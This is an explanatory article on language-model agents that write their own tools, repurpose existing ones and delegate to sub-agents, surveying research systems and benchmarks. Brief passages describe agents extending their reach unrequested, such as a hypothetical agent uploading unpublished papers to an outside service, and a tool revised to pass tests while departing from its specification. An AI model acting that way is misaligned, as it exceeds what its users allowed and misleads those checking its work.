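# Language-Model Agents That Make Their Own Tools and Recruit Other Agents

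## How an agent can extend its abilities while it works

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it can describe how to send an email or search a database, but it can't do either. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and receiving its result each time, until it stops. It acts through tools, which are functions or services it can call. Each tool has a name, a description, inputs and outputs. A coding agent might have separate tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.

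Developers usually choose an agent's tools before the work starts, and a task may need something they left out. An agent with sufficiently general tools can sometimes fill the gap at runtime, while it is working on the task. It can write a program, use a tool in a way its makers did not intend, or hand part of the work to another agent, a different model, a paid service or a person. This changes what the agent can call on and the text it has to work with, but the model itself stays the same.

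### The agent loop

The short definition in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. The model does only part of the work in this loop. An ordinary program surrounds it, and that program (or the model provider's servers) carries out every action. In outline, following Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the loop runs like this:

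1. The program sends the model the user's request, together with definitions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both.
3. The program runs each call and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back, and the model replies again.
5. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and that reply is the answer.

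Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows an agent as it repairs a file whose tests fail. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the file and the tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they pass. Its fourth reply is plain text announcing the repair, so the loop stops. Developers who use Anthropic's kit can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but neither cap is on by default. With an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase", the loop can run for a long time.

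Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agents, write a single step of the loop as a product of two probabilities. In simplified notation:

P(z, a | h) = P(z | h) × P(a | h, z)

Here h is the history of everything the model has observed, reasoned and done so far. The model first produces reasoning, z, from h, and then an action, a, such as a tool call or a final answer, from both h and z. An agent can change parts of this process without retraining. A new tool expands the set of actions from which a can come, and advice from another agent becomes part of h.

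### What a tool call contains

A model needs a tool's definition before it can call the tool. A weather tool's definition might have the name "get_weather", a one-line description, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts (in this case one required piece of text, the location). According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call consists of an identifier, the tool's name, and an input that fits the schema. The identifier lets the program match each result to its call when several calls are under way.

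Anthropic points out that the model never receives a tool's code, only its definition and the results it returns. A call to a three-line function can therefore look just like a call to a commercial service or another agent. This makes extending an agent fairly easy technically, since anything that can be presented to the model as a name, a description and a schema can serve as a tool. It also means that a model's choice between tools depends heavily on how well their descriptions are written.

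Liu and colleagues divide tool use into deciding when to use a tool, which one to select and how to write a valid call. All three assume that a suitable tool is available. When there is none, the agent usually finds out from a poor result. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* documents an agent-building framework in which a failed call does not end the loop. The model receives the error as a result and can try something else. Anthropic's kit handles a refusal of permission similarly. The model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. In both cases the message is added to the history and the agent gets another turn, which it may use to extend its own abilities.

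### The Model Context Protocol

Many of the tools an agent uses belong to somebody else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for finding and calling tools on outside servers. Its *Architecture overview* describes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as a code editor with an agent inside it. The server is a program that offers tools and may run on the same machine as the host or across the internet. The client is a component of the host that handles the connection to one server.

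A client uses a server's tools mainly through two requests. It sends "tools/list" to get the name, description and input schema of every tool on the server. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. The client sends "tools/call" to pass on a call that the model has written, and brings back the result. A server's list can change during use, and a client can subscribe to notices of such changes. An agent's tool library, the stored collection of tools it can choose from, may therefore grow while the agent works, without any action by the agent.

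In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The version it released that month makes each request self-contained, so a server doesn't need to store earlier ones. When a tool needs an answer from the user partway through a call, the server now returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project before it is created, or confirm a query that would delete data.

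*Tools* (2026), the tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification, allows a model to find and call tools automatically. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, so the application's developers decide how far to follow this. It does require applications to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

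### Why the context window limits a single agent

The context window is the text a model can consider at once, including the reply it is writing. Developers measure it in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. It holds 1,050,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a million in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, two models from September 2026.

An agent steadily fills even a large context window. The instructions, tool definitions, calls and results all stay in the window between turns, and one large file or long command output can add thousands of tokens. Tool definitions take up room even if the agent never calls the tools. By default, Anthropic's kit therefore defers loading MCP tool definitions and gives the model a search tool to load the ones it needs. For skills (stored packages of instructions, sometimes with code), it loads a short summary at the start and the rest only when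 the agent uses the skill.

Quality also suffers well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Context windows* uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. This happens partly because the model can relate each token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the pairs over which it must spread its attention. Training data also contains fewer long texts than short ones. According to Anthropic, the decline is gradual, and models remain highly capable at long lengths, though they are less precise in finding details and in reasoning across distant passages.

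One remedy is compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Specific early instructions can get lost in the summary. An agent can also keep notes in a file outside the context window and read them back later. Or it can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of the task and report back. The sub-agent has its own context window and may go through tens of thousands of tokens, then return a summary of one or two thousand.

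### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks an agent to compare the degradation rates that 40 papers report for a certain plastic. The papers give their data only as scanned graphs. The agent can open a page as an image, extract printed text, crop pictures to make thumbnails, run Python code in a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the code can reach), start sub-agents and ask the researcher questions. It has no graph reader (a tool that turns a curve in an image into a table of numbers), and its model has little knowledge of polymer chemistry.

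In its first turns, the agent opens a paper, finds the graph and calls the text extractor on that page. The extractor returns the caption and axis labels but no data, and no other tool in the agent's library can convert a picture of a curve into numbers.

At this point the agent could build a graph reader, repurpose something it already has, or delegate the job. It could also give up and tell the researcher which data it could not obtain. This is sometimes the right choice, because a clear report of failure is more useful than a table of guesses.

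The papers may also be too long to load all at once. At 15 pages each, they total 600 pages, which is the most that Anthropic accepts in a single request to its models with the largest context windows. The agent might just manage to load them all, though the request could still exceed the separate limit on its size. Even if the request went through, the agent would be reading graphs with a very full context window.

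### Four kinds of extension

People often run together four things an agent can do here. They differ in what they add and in what can go wrong.

An agent can combine its existing tools by writing a script that calls them, instead of calling them one at a time. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking the expenses of 20 employees against their budgets. Calling the tools one at a time takes 20 round trips through the model and puts thousands of expense items in the context window. A script pauses at each tool call, receives the result directly and continues, so only the final list of people who overspent reaches the model. In the plastics case, a script could go through all 40 papers and pick out the pages whose captions mention degradation. This saves a lot of reading, but the agent still has pictures rather than numbers, because the script can only do what the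 tools inside it do.

It can also use an existing tool for something it was not made to do. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes creative tool use as repurposing available objects by reasoning about their affordances (what their properties make possible) instead of relying on their usual function. The same idea applies to software. The cropping tool in the example exists to make thumbnails, but it takes the pixel coordinates of a rectangle, so the agent can use it as a ruler. The agent shrinks the rectangle until a data point sits in its corner and notes the coordinates. If 0 percent mass loss lies at pixel row 500 and 40 percent at row 100, a point at row 300 is halfway between them and stands for 20 percent. This arithmetic fails on a logarithmic axis, an error the tool's makers had no reason to guard against. If the axis runs from 1 to 100, the halfway point stands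 for 10, but the arithmetic gives about 50. Someone checking the agent's record afterwards would see only a long series of calls to a thumbnail tool.

Writing a new tool goes further, because it adds a new operation. Strands Agents' *Meta-Tooling Example* gives an agent an editor, a shell for running commands and a tool that loads other tools. When asked for a tool that counts characters, the agent writes a Python file containing the function and its definition (name, description and input schema). It then loads the file into its own registry and can call the counter like any other tool. A self-made tool for the plastics task would find the axes on each graph, trace the curve and return a table. Code that the agent runs once and throws away is a borderline case, because it may do the same work but has no name or description under which the agent could find it again. Keeping the tool saves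 effort over 40 papers, but a mistake in it may affect all of them.

Finally, the agent can delegate, which means handing a subtask to another agent, model, service or person. Liu and colleagues describe a common division of roles in which a leader breaks up the task and assigns the parts to workers, who carry them out. An agent that acts as the leader is an orchestrator. The benefit of delegation depends on who receives the work. In Anthropic's kit, a sub-agent starts a fresh conversation without the earlier turns of the agent that started it, and returns only its final response. Giving ten such sub-agents four papers each would free space in the crowded context window, but if they ran on the same model with the same tools, they would know no more chemistry than the agent that started them.

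Answering the researcher's question takes knowledge of chemistry as well as exact numbers. Some of the papers might measure lost mass and others the carbon dioxide given off, at different temperatures, and even a perfect graph reader would put all the numbers in one table without warning that they aren't comparable. A specialist model or a human chemist could point this out. The drawbacks of outside help include expense, delay and having to show the papers to somebody else.

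An agent can combine these methods. For example, it might write the graph reader, give it to sub-agents along with the papers, and ask the researcher which measure of degradation to use.

### Provided for, or unrequested

Each of the four can happen by design. In the character-counting example from Strands Agents, the developers gave the agent a tool loader and instructions for naming, structuring and creating new tools, and the user then asked for one. Anthropic's kit has a built-in tool for starting sub-agents. Because the designers planned for these extensions, they could consider in advance where the code would run and what a sub-agent would be able to reach.

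General tools also let an agent extend its abilities when neither its designers nor its user asked it to. Developers may include a shell so that an agent can run tests, but a shell will run almost any program the agent writes. An agent's access to a tool therefore doesn't mean that anyone wanted the agent to use it in that way.

An ability that nobody asked the agent to add may still be permitted and harmless. Suppose the sandbox in the plastics example was provided for simple statistics, and nobody mentioned building tools or using outside services. The researcher might be delighted to find that the agent had written a working graph reader, but much less pleased to learn that it had uploaded the papers to a commercial digitising service, particularly if some were unpublished manuscripts.

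## Writing a new tool in the middle of a task

Three projects from May 2023 set the pattern for agents that write their own tools, and each contributed an idea that later systems kept.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, separated making a tool from using it. In their system, LATM, GPT-4 receives three solved examples of a task and writes a Python function that solves them. It then turns three further examples into tests and packages the function with instructions for calling it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much, uses the finished tool for every later case. When the task was to find a meeting time that suited everyone, the tool raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 19 to 100 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in all five attempts to make this tool itself, and it also failed all five attempts on two of the other five tasks.

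*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) has the model first write a general function, such as a solver for three simultaneous equations, and then decide how to call it for the question at hand. If the code fails, the model receives the error message and rewrites the function or the call. With this method, ChatGPT solved 59.7 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 53.9 percent when it wrote one-off programs and had the same opportunity to repair them.

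*Voyager* (2023) added a growing library of programs that its agent writes to play Minecraft. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one agent picks the next goal based on the surroundings and the inventory, another writes code to reach it, and a third checks the outcome and gives feedback on failures. Successful programs go into the library, where later programs can build on them. The library also helped the agent with unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world.

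Later frameworks have applied these ideas to other work, such as scientific calculation and software repair. General coding agents now also write tools when given little more than a place to save files. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had such a workspace for OSWorld 2, a set of computer tasks. It saved at least one program in 84.8 percent of the tasks and 776 programs overall, only about a quarter of which ran more than once. One task required finding medical records among the files on a desktop. The agent wrote a tool that combined all the image files into a single picture, so it could read them together instead of opening each one.

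### Test-Time Tool Evolution, step by step

Test-Time Tool Evolution (TTE), from January 2026, has explicit rules for when an agent should build a tool and when it should keep one. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, designed it for scientific calculations that arrive one after another. In simplified notation, the aim is to maximise this sum over all the problems:

Σ [ solved(P, L) − λ × |L| ]

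Here P is the current problem, L is the current library and |L| is the number of tools in it. The term "solved" is 1 if the agent solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ is the penalty for keeping one tool in the library for one problem. If λ were 0.001, keeping a tool for 200 problems would add up to a penalty of 0.2, so the tool would be worth keeping if it turned a single failure into a success.

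Tools can combine in too many ways for a program to find the best series of libraries, so TTE makes one decision at a time. Its working rules use a limit of 500 tools and a check for duplicates in place of λ.

The scanned graphs from the plastics example show how the rules work. Suppose the agent's library already holds a unit converter and a function that maps one range of numbers linearly onto another. The similarity scores below are invented.

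First, a model splits the problem into operations. For one paper, these might be locating the axes, tracing the curve, converting pixel positions into values, and converting hours into days. Splitting helps the search that follows. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a library of 100 tools, Lu and colleagues measured 36.4 percent accuracy when the system searched with each operation separately and 31.3 percent when it searched with the whole question.

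Next, the system looks for a tool for each operation. An embedding model turns each description, whether of an operation or of a tool, into a long list of numbers. The system then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The build-or-reuse rule is:

- if the best similarity in the library is at least τ, reuse that tool
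- otherwise, build a new one

Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ where it best balances false matches against missed ones. If τ is 0.75, for example, the agent reuses the unit converter for "convert hours into days", which matches it at 0.92. The closest match for "trace the curve" scores only 0.31, so the agent has to build a new tool.

The model builds a tool by writing a Python function, a description of its inputs, outputs and units, and a small test. The tool must pass three checks: the code has to be valid Python, it has to run, and its results have to make sense in the field. A curve tracer that reported a mass loss of 130 percent should fail the third check. Lu and colleagues write the chance of passing as a product, P(syntax) × P(execution) × P(domain), so with a 90 percent chance at each check, only about 73 percent of tools would pass all three. TTE never stores a tool that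 fails, and the agent falls back on plain reasoning or a one-off program.

If a tool passes, TTE uses it on the current problem. Before adding the tool to the library, TTE splits it into smaller functions, because a later problem may need only some of them. The graph reader, for example, might be split into an axis finder, a curve tracer and a converter from pixels to values. According to Lu and colleagues, if a tool splits into k parts and p is the chance that a future problem needs only a part, the expected reuse of the parts is at least k × p times that of the whole tool. With four parts and a chance of one half, expected reuse would at least double.

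TTE then compares each part with the tools in its library and rejects any part whose similarity to an existing tool is 0.8 or higher. The pixel converter does nearly the same thing as the straight-line function already in the library, so TTE drops it and adds one to the older function's use count. If the library grows past 500 tools, TTE also deletes those with few uses.

The agent could misread a graph in a later paper if the graph has a logarithmic axis. The search compares only descriptions, so "convert pixel positions into values" would still match the straight-line function well. The agent would then reuse that function and get the wrong values, just as it would if it measured with the cropping tool. Even if the agent wrote a logarithmic version, the duplicate check might reject it as too similar to the old one.

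### What the TTE results show

Lu and colleagues publish a trace of TTE working out the molar mass of a gas. The agent found existing tools for three of the four steps but had none for the volume of one mole, so it wrote a function for RT/P, where R is the gas constant, T the temperature and P the pressure. At 330 kelvin and 20,000 pascals this comes to about 137 litres. Multiplying by the density of 1.23 grams per litre gives 169 grams per mole, which is correct. Without tools, the model's answer was 76.9. (The trace itself lists the volume as 13.738 litres, about a tenth of the true figure.)

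Their other published case, calculating how much silver a current of 8.46 amperes deposits in eight hours, is less reassuring. Lu and colleagues present the agent's answer of 31.6 grams as a success because the reference answer is 33.98 grams, but Faraday's law gives about 272 grams. Such an error matters because they also used reference answers to decide which tools to admit to their benchmark's library, so a wrong answer could let in a faulty tool.

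The main experiments started with an empty library and ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which LATM was already using in 2023 as its cheap model for applying tools. The results are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to what agents on current models can do.

| Method | SciBench accuracy | SciEval accuracy | SciEvo accuracy | SciEvo tools used at least 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
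| Step-by-step reasoning, no tools | 27% | 18% | 33% | – |
| CREATOR | 27% | 22% | 49% | 2% |
| KTCE | 37% | 24% | 55% | 4% |
| CheMatAgent | 34% | 23% | 56% | 17% |
| TTE | 45% | 30% | 62% | 41% |

KTCE finishes making its tools before it is given any test problem, according to *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026). TTE outperforms it by six to eight points, which is some evidence for building tools during the task.

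SciEvo deserves less weight than the other two tests, since Lu and colleagues created it with TTE itself. TTE used 94 percent of its tools at least twice on SciEvo, but 35 percent on SciEval, where only 5 percent reached ten uses. The gain from having any tools is also uncertain, because GPT-3.5-turbo without tools scores 50 to 55 percent on SciEvo in a breakdown by subject, but 33 percent in the table. Measured from the higher scores, a library of 100 tools adds only 6 to 11 points.

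A correct final answer doesn't prove that the tool behind it is sound or worth keeping. Those are questions for tool-making benchmarks such as *Tool-Genesis* (2026).

### Turning published code into tools

TTE's tools are short functions. Reading a poor scan might require a trained image model with many supporting packages, which an agent can't sensibly write from scratch. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolMaker, a system that instead builds tools from software scientists have already published. A user gives ToolMaker a short description of the task, a link to the code and a list of inputs with example values.

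An agent first installs the software and its dependencies, and ToolMaker saves the state of the machine as a snapshot. A second agent explores the code, and a model plans and writes a function that performs the task. ToolMaker runs this function on the example. If the output is implausible or contains errors, an agent looks for the cause, the model rewrites the function, and ToolMaker adds a summary of the attempt to the history. Every attempt starts from the clean snapshot, so changes that a failed attempt made to the machine don't carry over to the next one.

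Wölflein and colleagues tested this on 15 tasks, most of them medical, and judged each tool by running it on inputs that ToolMaker had not been given. ToolMaker made 12 correct tools. OpenHands, a general coding agent running on the same model (GPT-4o), made three, and failed to install the software in seven of the 15 tasks. Part of ToolMaker's lead came from working longer on each tool. It averaged about 22 actions and 94 cents per tool, while OpenHands averaged fewer than eight actions and 15 cents. For one task, training a classifier on images of tissue, ToolMaker needed nine rounds of repair, during which it found that it had to extract features from the images first.

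The researchers had chosen only software that they could install themselves, so ToolMaker would probably succeed less often on an arbitrary repository. In one of the three failures, a tool for analysing proteins worked on two test inputs but failed on a third, which contained a marker for a missing part of the sequence. When Wölflein and colleagues put such a marker in the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. A graph reader that an agent had tried only on ordinary axes could fail on a logarithmic one for the same reason.

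### Deciding when to build

In ToolMaker, a person decides that a tool is needed, but an agent in the middle of a task has to notice this itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that build tools when their existing ones fail from agents that explore and collect tools before a particular task needs them. Most recent work on agents that extend themselves during a task belongs to the first group, though what prompts the agent to build a tool varies.

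*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that fixes software faults and starts with only a shell. After each command, the program adds a short message prompting the agent to reflect on its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help. A tool here is a script that the agent saves and runs.

Many of these scripts replace standard commands with more convenient ones. For example, the usual command for replacing text in a file reports success even if it finds nothing to replace, so the agent wrote an editor that prints a warning in that case. Other tools are for a single problem. While repairing a library catalogue that used MARC, a specialised format for bibliographic records, the agent wrote a program that displays the contents of MARC files in readable form. It could hardly have known it would need this before looking at the fault.

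With Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent solved 77.4 percent of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the same basic agent without the tool-making prompts solved 74.2 percent. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 70.6 to 75.4 percent. The basic agent also had a shell and could already write scripts, so Xia and colleagues mainly added encouragement to do so.

The timing of that encouragement seems to matter. In a trial on 50 of the problems, the agent solved 62 percent without prompting to make tools, 64 percent when only the opening instructions mentioned them, and 76 percent with a reminder after every step. The reminders hardly changed the number of tools, which went from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem, so the gain may have come from more suitable tools. The sample is small, however, and the 12-point gain from adding reminders amounts to six problems. Encouragement can also do harm.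 GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, fell from 44 to 14 percent because it misunderstood the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop.

An agent can also write a new tool when a search of its library fails. TTE follows this rule. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does too, but moves the building work out of the main conversation. The agent issues a "build ticket" summarising what it needs. A separate loop writes the code and its tests, runs them in a sandbox, and has another model review the result, so the debugging takes up no room in the main task's context window. The system merges similar tools and discards poor ones between tasks, because doing so immediately would slow the agent down.

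CAR (Create And Replan) responds to gaps in a plan and to failures in carrying it out. *CAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that first requires the 100th Fibonacci number. (Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it.) The agent has no tool for this, so its plan includes writing one. The first version calls itself repeatedly until it hits Python's recursion limit, which no change to the input will fix. After up to three local retries, a model diagnoses the fault. The planner then keeps the steps that worked and rewrites the rest, using a function that counts upwards through the sequence. This function works, and the agent reuses it for a later question about the 35th number.

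Wang and colleagues tested CAR on 995 questions after removing the tools that consist purely of logic, such as a Fibonacci calculator. They kept the tools that fetch outside information, which no agent could replace by writing code. With CAR, the model Qwen3-Plus solved 53.9 percent of the questions, almost as many as with the full set of tools (54.6 percent). The best standard method solved 45.0 percent. Tool creation added less than four points of this roughly nine-point lead, since a version of CAR that could revise its plans but not create tools solved 50.1 percent.

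### New uses for existing tools

An agent can sometimes reuse a tool made for another job instead of building a new one. Lu and colleagues tested a mild form of this with TTE-Adapt, which starts with a library of tools from one science and applies it to another. With no tools, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 53.5 percent of questions correctly in both chemistry and physics. A library made for materials science raised this to 56.1 percent in chemistry and 58.5 percent in physics. When the agent could also add its own tools, it reached 59.5 and 61.8 percent.

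Once the agent could write new tools, it used only 23 percent of the old materials tools in chemistry and 25 percent in physics. Lu and colleagues consider low reuse a good sign as long as basic tools such as unit converters remain in use, because it suggests that the agent was ignoring unsuitable tools. But a unit converter does the same thing in every science, so using it in chemistry doesn't require the agent to see a possibility that the tool's name and description don't mention, as using a thumbnail cropper as a ruler does.

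*CreativityBench* comes closer to testing that kind of insight, with household objects instead of software. Qian and colleagues gave ten models about 14,000 problems, each with a list of objects and the properties of their parts. The model had to choose an object, name the part that makes the solution possible and explain how to use it. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is hard and sharp. On average, models chose the right object 51 percent of the time, but got both the object and the part right only 19 percent of the time.

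General reasoning ability did not predict success well. GPT-5.2 found the right part in 18 percent of cases and the much smaller Qwen3-32B in 26 percent, although GPT-5.2 gave better explanations once it had the right part. Within the Qwen3 family, the model with 32 billion parameters scored only one percentage point higher than the one with 14 billion. Uncommon uses were harder than common ones. In a preliminary experiment on similar problems, Qian and colleagues told a model to list every object's parts and properties before answering. Its solutions became slightly more practical but less creative.

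These scores may understate what the models could do. GPT-5.2 generated the objects, their uses and the problems. Each problem has a single accepted answer, so a model that proposed a different workable solution would get no credit, though the researchers used automatic checks to remove problems with a better alternative. The tested models are also several releases behind those of late 2026.

*PainterBench* (2026) tests creativity with actual software tools. Agents complete unfinished drawings, a standard exercise in research on human creativity, using drawing tools they did not encounter in training. Across 14 models, creative ability only partly carried over to the unfamiliar tools. The agents revised their drawings little, and each model repeated a small set of ideas across trials. However, the agents used the drawing tools for their intended purpose, and neither benchmark measures how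 often an agent finds a new purpose for software, which is the skill that the cropping tool requires.

### Invention or ordinary programming

Most of the self-made tools in these studies would look familiar to programmers. GPT-4's tools in LATM sorted words, tried every ordering of five objects and found the overlap between time slots. TTE's function for molar volume is a rearranged school formula. In the CAR experiments, Wang and colleagues deliberately removed only tools that they thought a model could write from what it had learned in training. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), which builds tools for quantum simulation, gives its agents indexes of existing software libraries and lets them consult guidance documents chosen by users, so that the tools follow established scientific practice. On this reading, agents are doing ordinary programming, and what is new is that they do it unprompted,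 at the right moment, and save the result.

On a more generous reading, recognising the need for a tool is part of inventing it, and human inventors also mostly combine existing parts. Nobody told Live-SWE-agent to write a viewer for catalogue records, or the agent in *CUAWright* to paste a folder of images into one picture. Live-SWE-agent also wrote an analyser for Go programs, which helped it solve a problem that the best earlier agent had failed to solve.

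*VESTA* (2026) offers some support for this view. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find statistical distributions that fit datasets. It did better with a toolkit prepared by experts when it could also write its own tools, which suggests that its tools supplied something the experts had left out. But the agent soon ran out of new ideas. When it could keep its tools from one run to the next, it had collected only four different ones after 50 runs.

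The two readings differ mainly over what a tool must be new to. Many of these tools were new to the agent's library, and a few were new to the people who set the task. None of the studies shows a tool that uses a method new to its field. They weren't designed to detect one, because they score agents' results and don't compare the tools' methods with existing work. If the plastics agent found an unknown way to separate overlapping curves, it would earn the same score as an agent that got the same numbers with a textbook technique.

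## Whether self-made tools work and are worth keeping

An agent with a faulty tool can still reach a correct answer. Suppose the plastics agent has written its graph reader, and the researcher checks one value by hand and finds it right. The agent may have ignored the tool and estimated the value from the picture. Or the tool may fail on logarithmic axes, which this graph didn't have. If the question was only which of two plastics degrades faster, the answer could be right even if the tool made both rates ten times too high. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong, as in the silver calculation from Test-Time Tool Evolution.

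A wrong answer doesn't prove that the tool is faulty, since the agent may have given it a value in hours instead of days. To find out whether a tool works, someone has to test it on its own, with inputs that the current task may not contain.

### Four levels of checking

*Tool-Genesis*, a benchmark from March 2026, tests tools in this way. It uses MCP servers that people had published on the web, excluding those that failed to run, needed outside accounts or closely resembled others. The remaining 86 servers contain 508 tools. The benchmark also has 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests. Each unit test calls one tool with fixed inputs and compares the output with an expected one. Language models wrote the tasks and some of the tests, and three reviewers checked them.

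A model taking the benchmark receives a plain description of what a server should do, and has to design the tools as well as program them. One of the original servers searches Airbnb listings, for example, and its search tool accepts twelve inputs but requires only the location. The work has two stages:

P(s, e | x) = P(s | x) × P(e | s)

Here x is the description, s is the set of tool definitions and e is the working code. Because the code follows the definitions, an input that the model forgets in the first stage will be missing from the finished tool. The tools then go through four levels of checks:

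1. Does the server start? It must return a valid list of tools and respond when the testers launch it, which they try three times.
2. Do the tools have the right interface? A program pairs them with the original server's tools and compares their names and inputs.
3. Do they return the right outputs? The unit tests come in a relaxed set and a strict set, which adds extreme and invalid inputs.
4. Do they help to solve tasks? An agent running on Qwen3-14B attempts the tasks with the new tools and again with the originals, and a language model judges both attempts.

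Each model wrote its tools in two ways. In the one-shot version, it wrote everything without running any code. In the repair version, it worked as an agent for up to ten steps, running its code in a sandbox and fixing what failed. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from the main results table, because the paper's text gives different figures for some models.

| Check | GPT-5.1, one-shot | GPT-5.1, with repair | Gemini 3 Flash, one-shot | Gemini 3 Flash, with repair |
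|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid list of tools | 0.826 | 0.895 | 0.872 | 0.849 |
| Server starts and responds | 0.759 | 0.941 | 0.140 | 0.977 |
| Interface matches the original | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.912 |
| Relaxed unit tests | 0.281 | 0.421 | 0.084 | 0.448 |
| Strict unit tests | 0.161 | 0.246 | 0.037 | 0.255 |
| Task success | 0.372 | 0.604 | 0.103 | 0.581 |

Most of Gemini's one-shot servers did not start, so their tools could not pass the later checks. GPT-5.1's servers usually started the first time, and repair still raised its task success from 0.372 to 0.604. Repair raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, from 0.012 to 0.332, close to GPT-5.1's one-shot score.

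Repair helped much less on the strict tests, where GPT-5.1 reached only 0.246. A tool can fail these tests and still be useful, because an ordinary task may never involve an extreme or invalid input. For example, the graph reader could help with most of the 40 papers and still return a made-up curve for a blank page.

The scores from both checks are better for comparing one-shot writing with repair than for estimating how often a self-made tool works. In the paper's detailed definition, half of a unit-test score depends on whether the output has the expected structure and half on how similar its text is to the expected text. A graph-reading tool that reported a mass loss of 50 percent instead of 20 would still get full marks for structure. The published formula for task success divides the original tools' shortfall from a perfect mark by the new tools' shortfall, rather than giving the share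 of tasks solved. If the original tools earned 0.9 and the new tools 0.8, the result would be 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. As printed, the formula also gives zero whenever the original tools earn a perfect mark, so it may contain a mistake.

### Building tools before the work starts

An agent in the middle of a task has little to test a tool against, but the developers of an alarm system at Amazon had much more because they built their tools in advance. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes their agent, which handles alarms at the outbound dock of a fulfilment centre, where workers and robots sort packages and load them for delivery. A blockage can spread across the dock within minutes.

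To handle an alarm, the agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision steps, such as checking whether a robot's error rate is above a threshold, and 19 possible actions. An alarm usually involves three to ten of the decisions. In the original system, a sub-agent wrote new code to fetch and process the data for each decision, so it repeatedly translated the same instructions into much the same code. The most complex alarms could take more than 100 turns.

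The new system prepares one tool for each decision. First, an agent works through three sample cases using the live data. This leaves a record of field names, typical values, working code and whether the agent's conclusion was right. A model writes a tool from the written procedure and this record. The system then runs the tool on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers. If the tool fails on any of them, a model diagnoses the fault and the tool-maker rewrites the tool, for up to three rounds.

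Kujanpää and colleagues counted a tool as correct only if it gave the right answer on every case in a separate test set. Working from the written procedure alone, GLM-4.7 produced a correct tool 75.7 percent of the time. Adding the record of live data raised this to 84.9 percent, adding repair instead raised it to 89.3 percent, and adding both raised it to 94.5 percent. In the library they put into service, 42 of 44 tools passed every test case.

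With the tools, the median time to handle an alarm in production fell by 42 percent. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8 to 1.8 percent with one model and from 1.7 to 0.8 percent with another. The sub-agent had sometimes measured something slightly different from what the procedure specified, or reported a correct conclusion wrongly, and a fixed tool makes neither mistake.

The tools also allowed a simpler design. Each returns only a short result, so the main agent can call it directly, without the sub-agent. In a controlled comparison, this cut the median time by a further 62 percent. If a tool crashes, the agent writes code for that one decision instead.

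These results favour building tools in advance when the same work comes up often and someone can specify it beforehand. An agent that finds an unfamiliar file format during a repair, for example, can't have a tool ready for it. The results don't show whether building in advance is better than building during a task, because the comparison was with code that the agent wrote and threw away. They also come from a single application, described by the company that runs it.

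Some of the advantage may carry over to tools built mid-task. Given only five cases with known answers per decision, the process still produced a correct tool 91.8 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.6. A version with no known answers reached 91.6 percent by writing ten candidate tools, comparing their outputs and having other models review them. The plastics researcher could read five graphs by hand, preferably including one with a logarithmic axis, and give the agent those values to test against.

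However, passing more tests doesn't always make a tool better. One decision in the Amazon procedure required the average load on a conveyor belt over five minutes. The first version of the tool was nearly right, but it left out readings taken exactly at the start of the period and failed six cases. The repaired version used a ten-minute average, which failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure. When Kujanpää and colleagues added cases for situations the tests had missed and clarified the ambiguous instruction, the share of correct tools rose to 99.9 percent.

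### Skills written by agents and by people

*Tool-Genesis* tested models from 2025 and earlier. More recent comparisons mostly involve skills, which contain instructions and sometimes scripts, so an agent that writes a skill may be making both a tool and a guide to using it.

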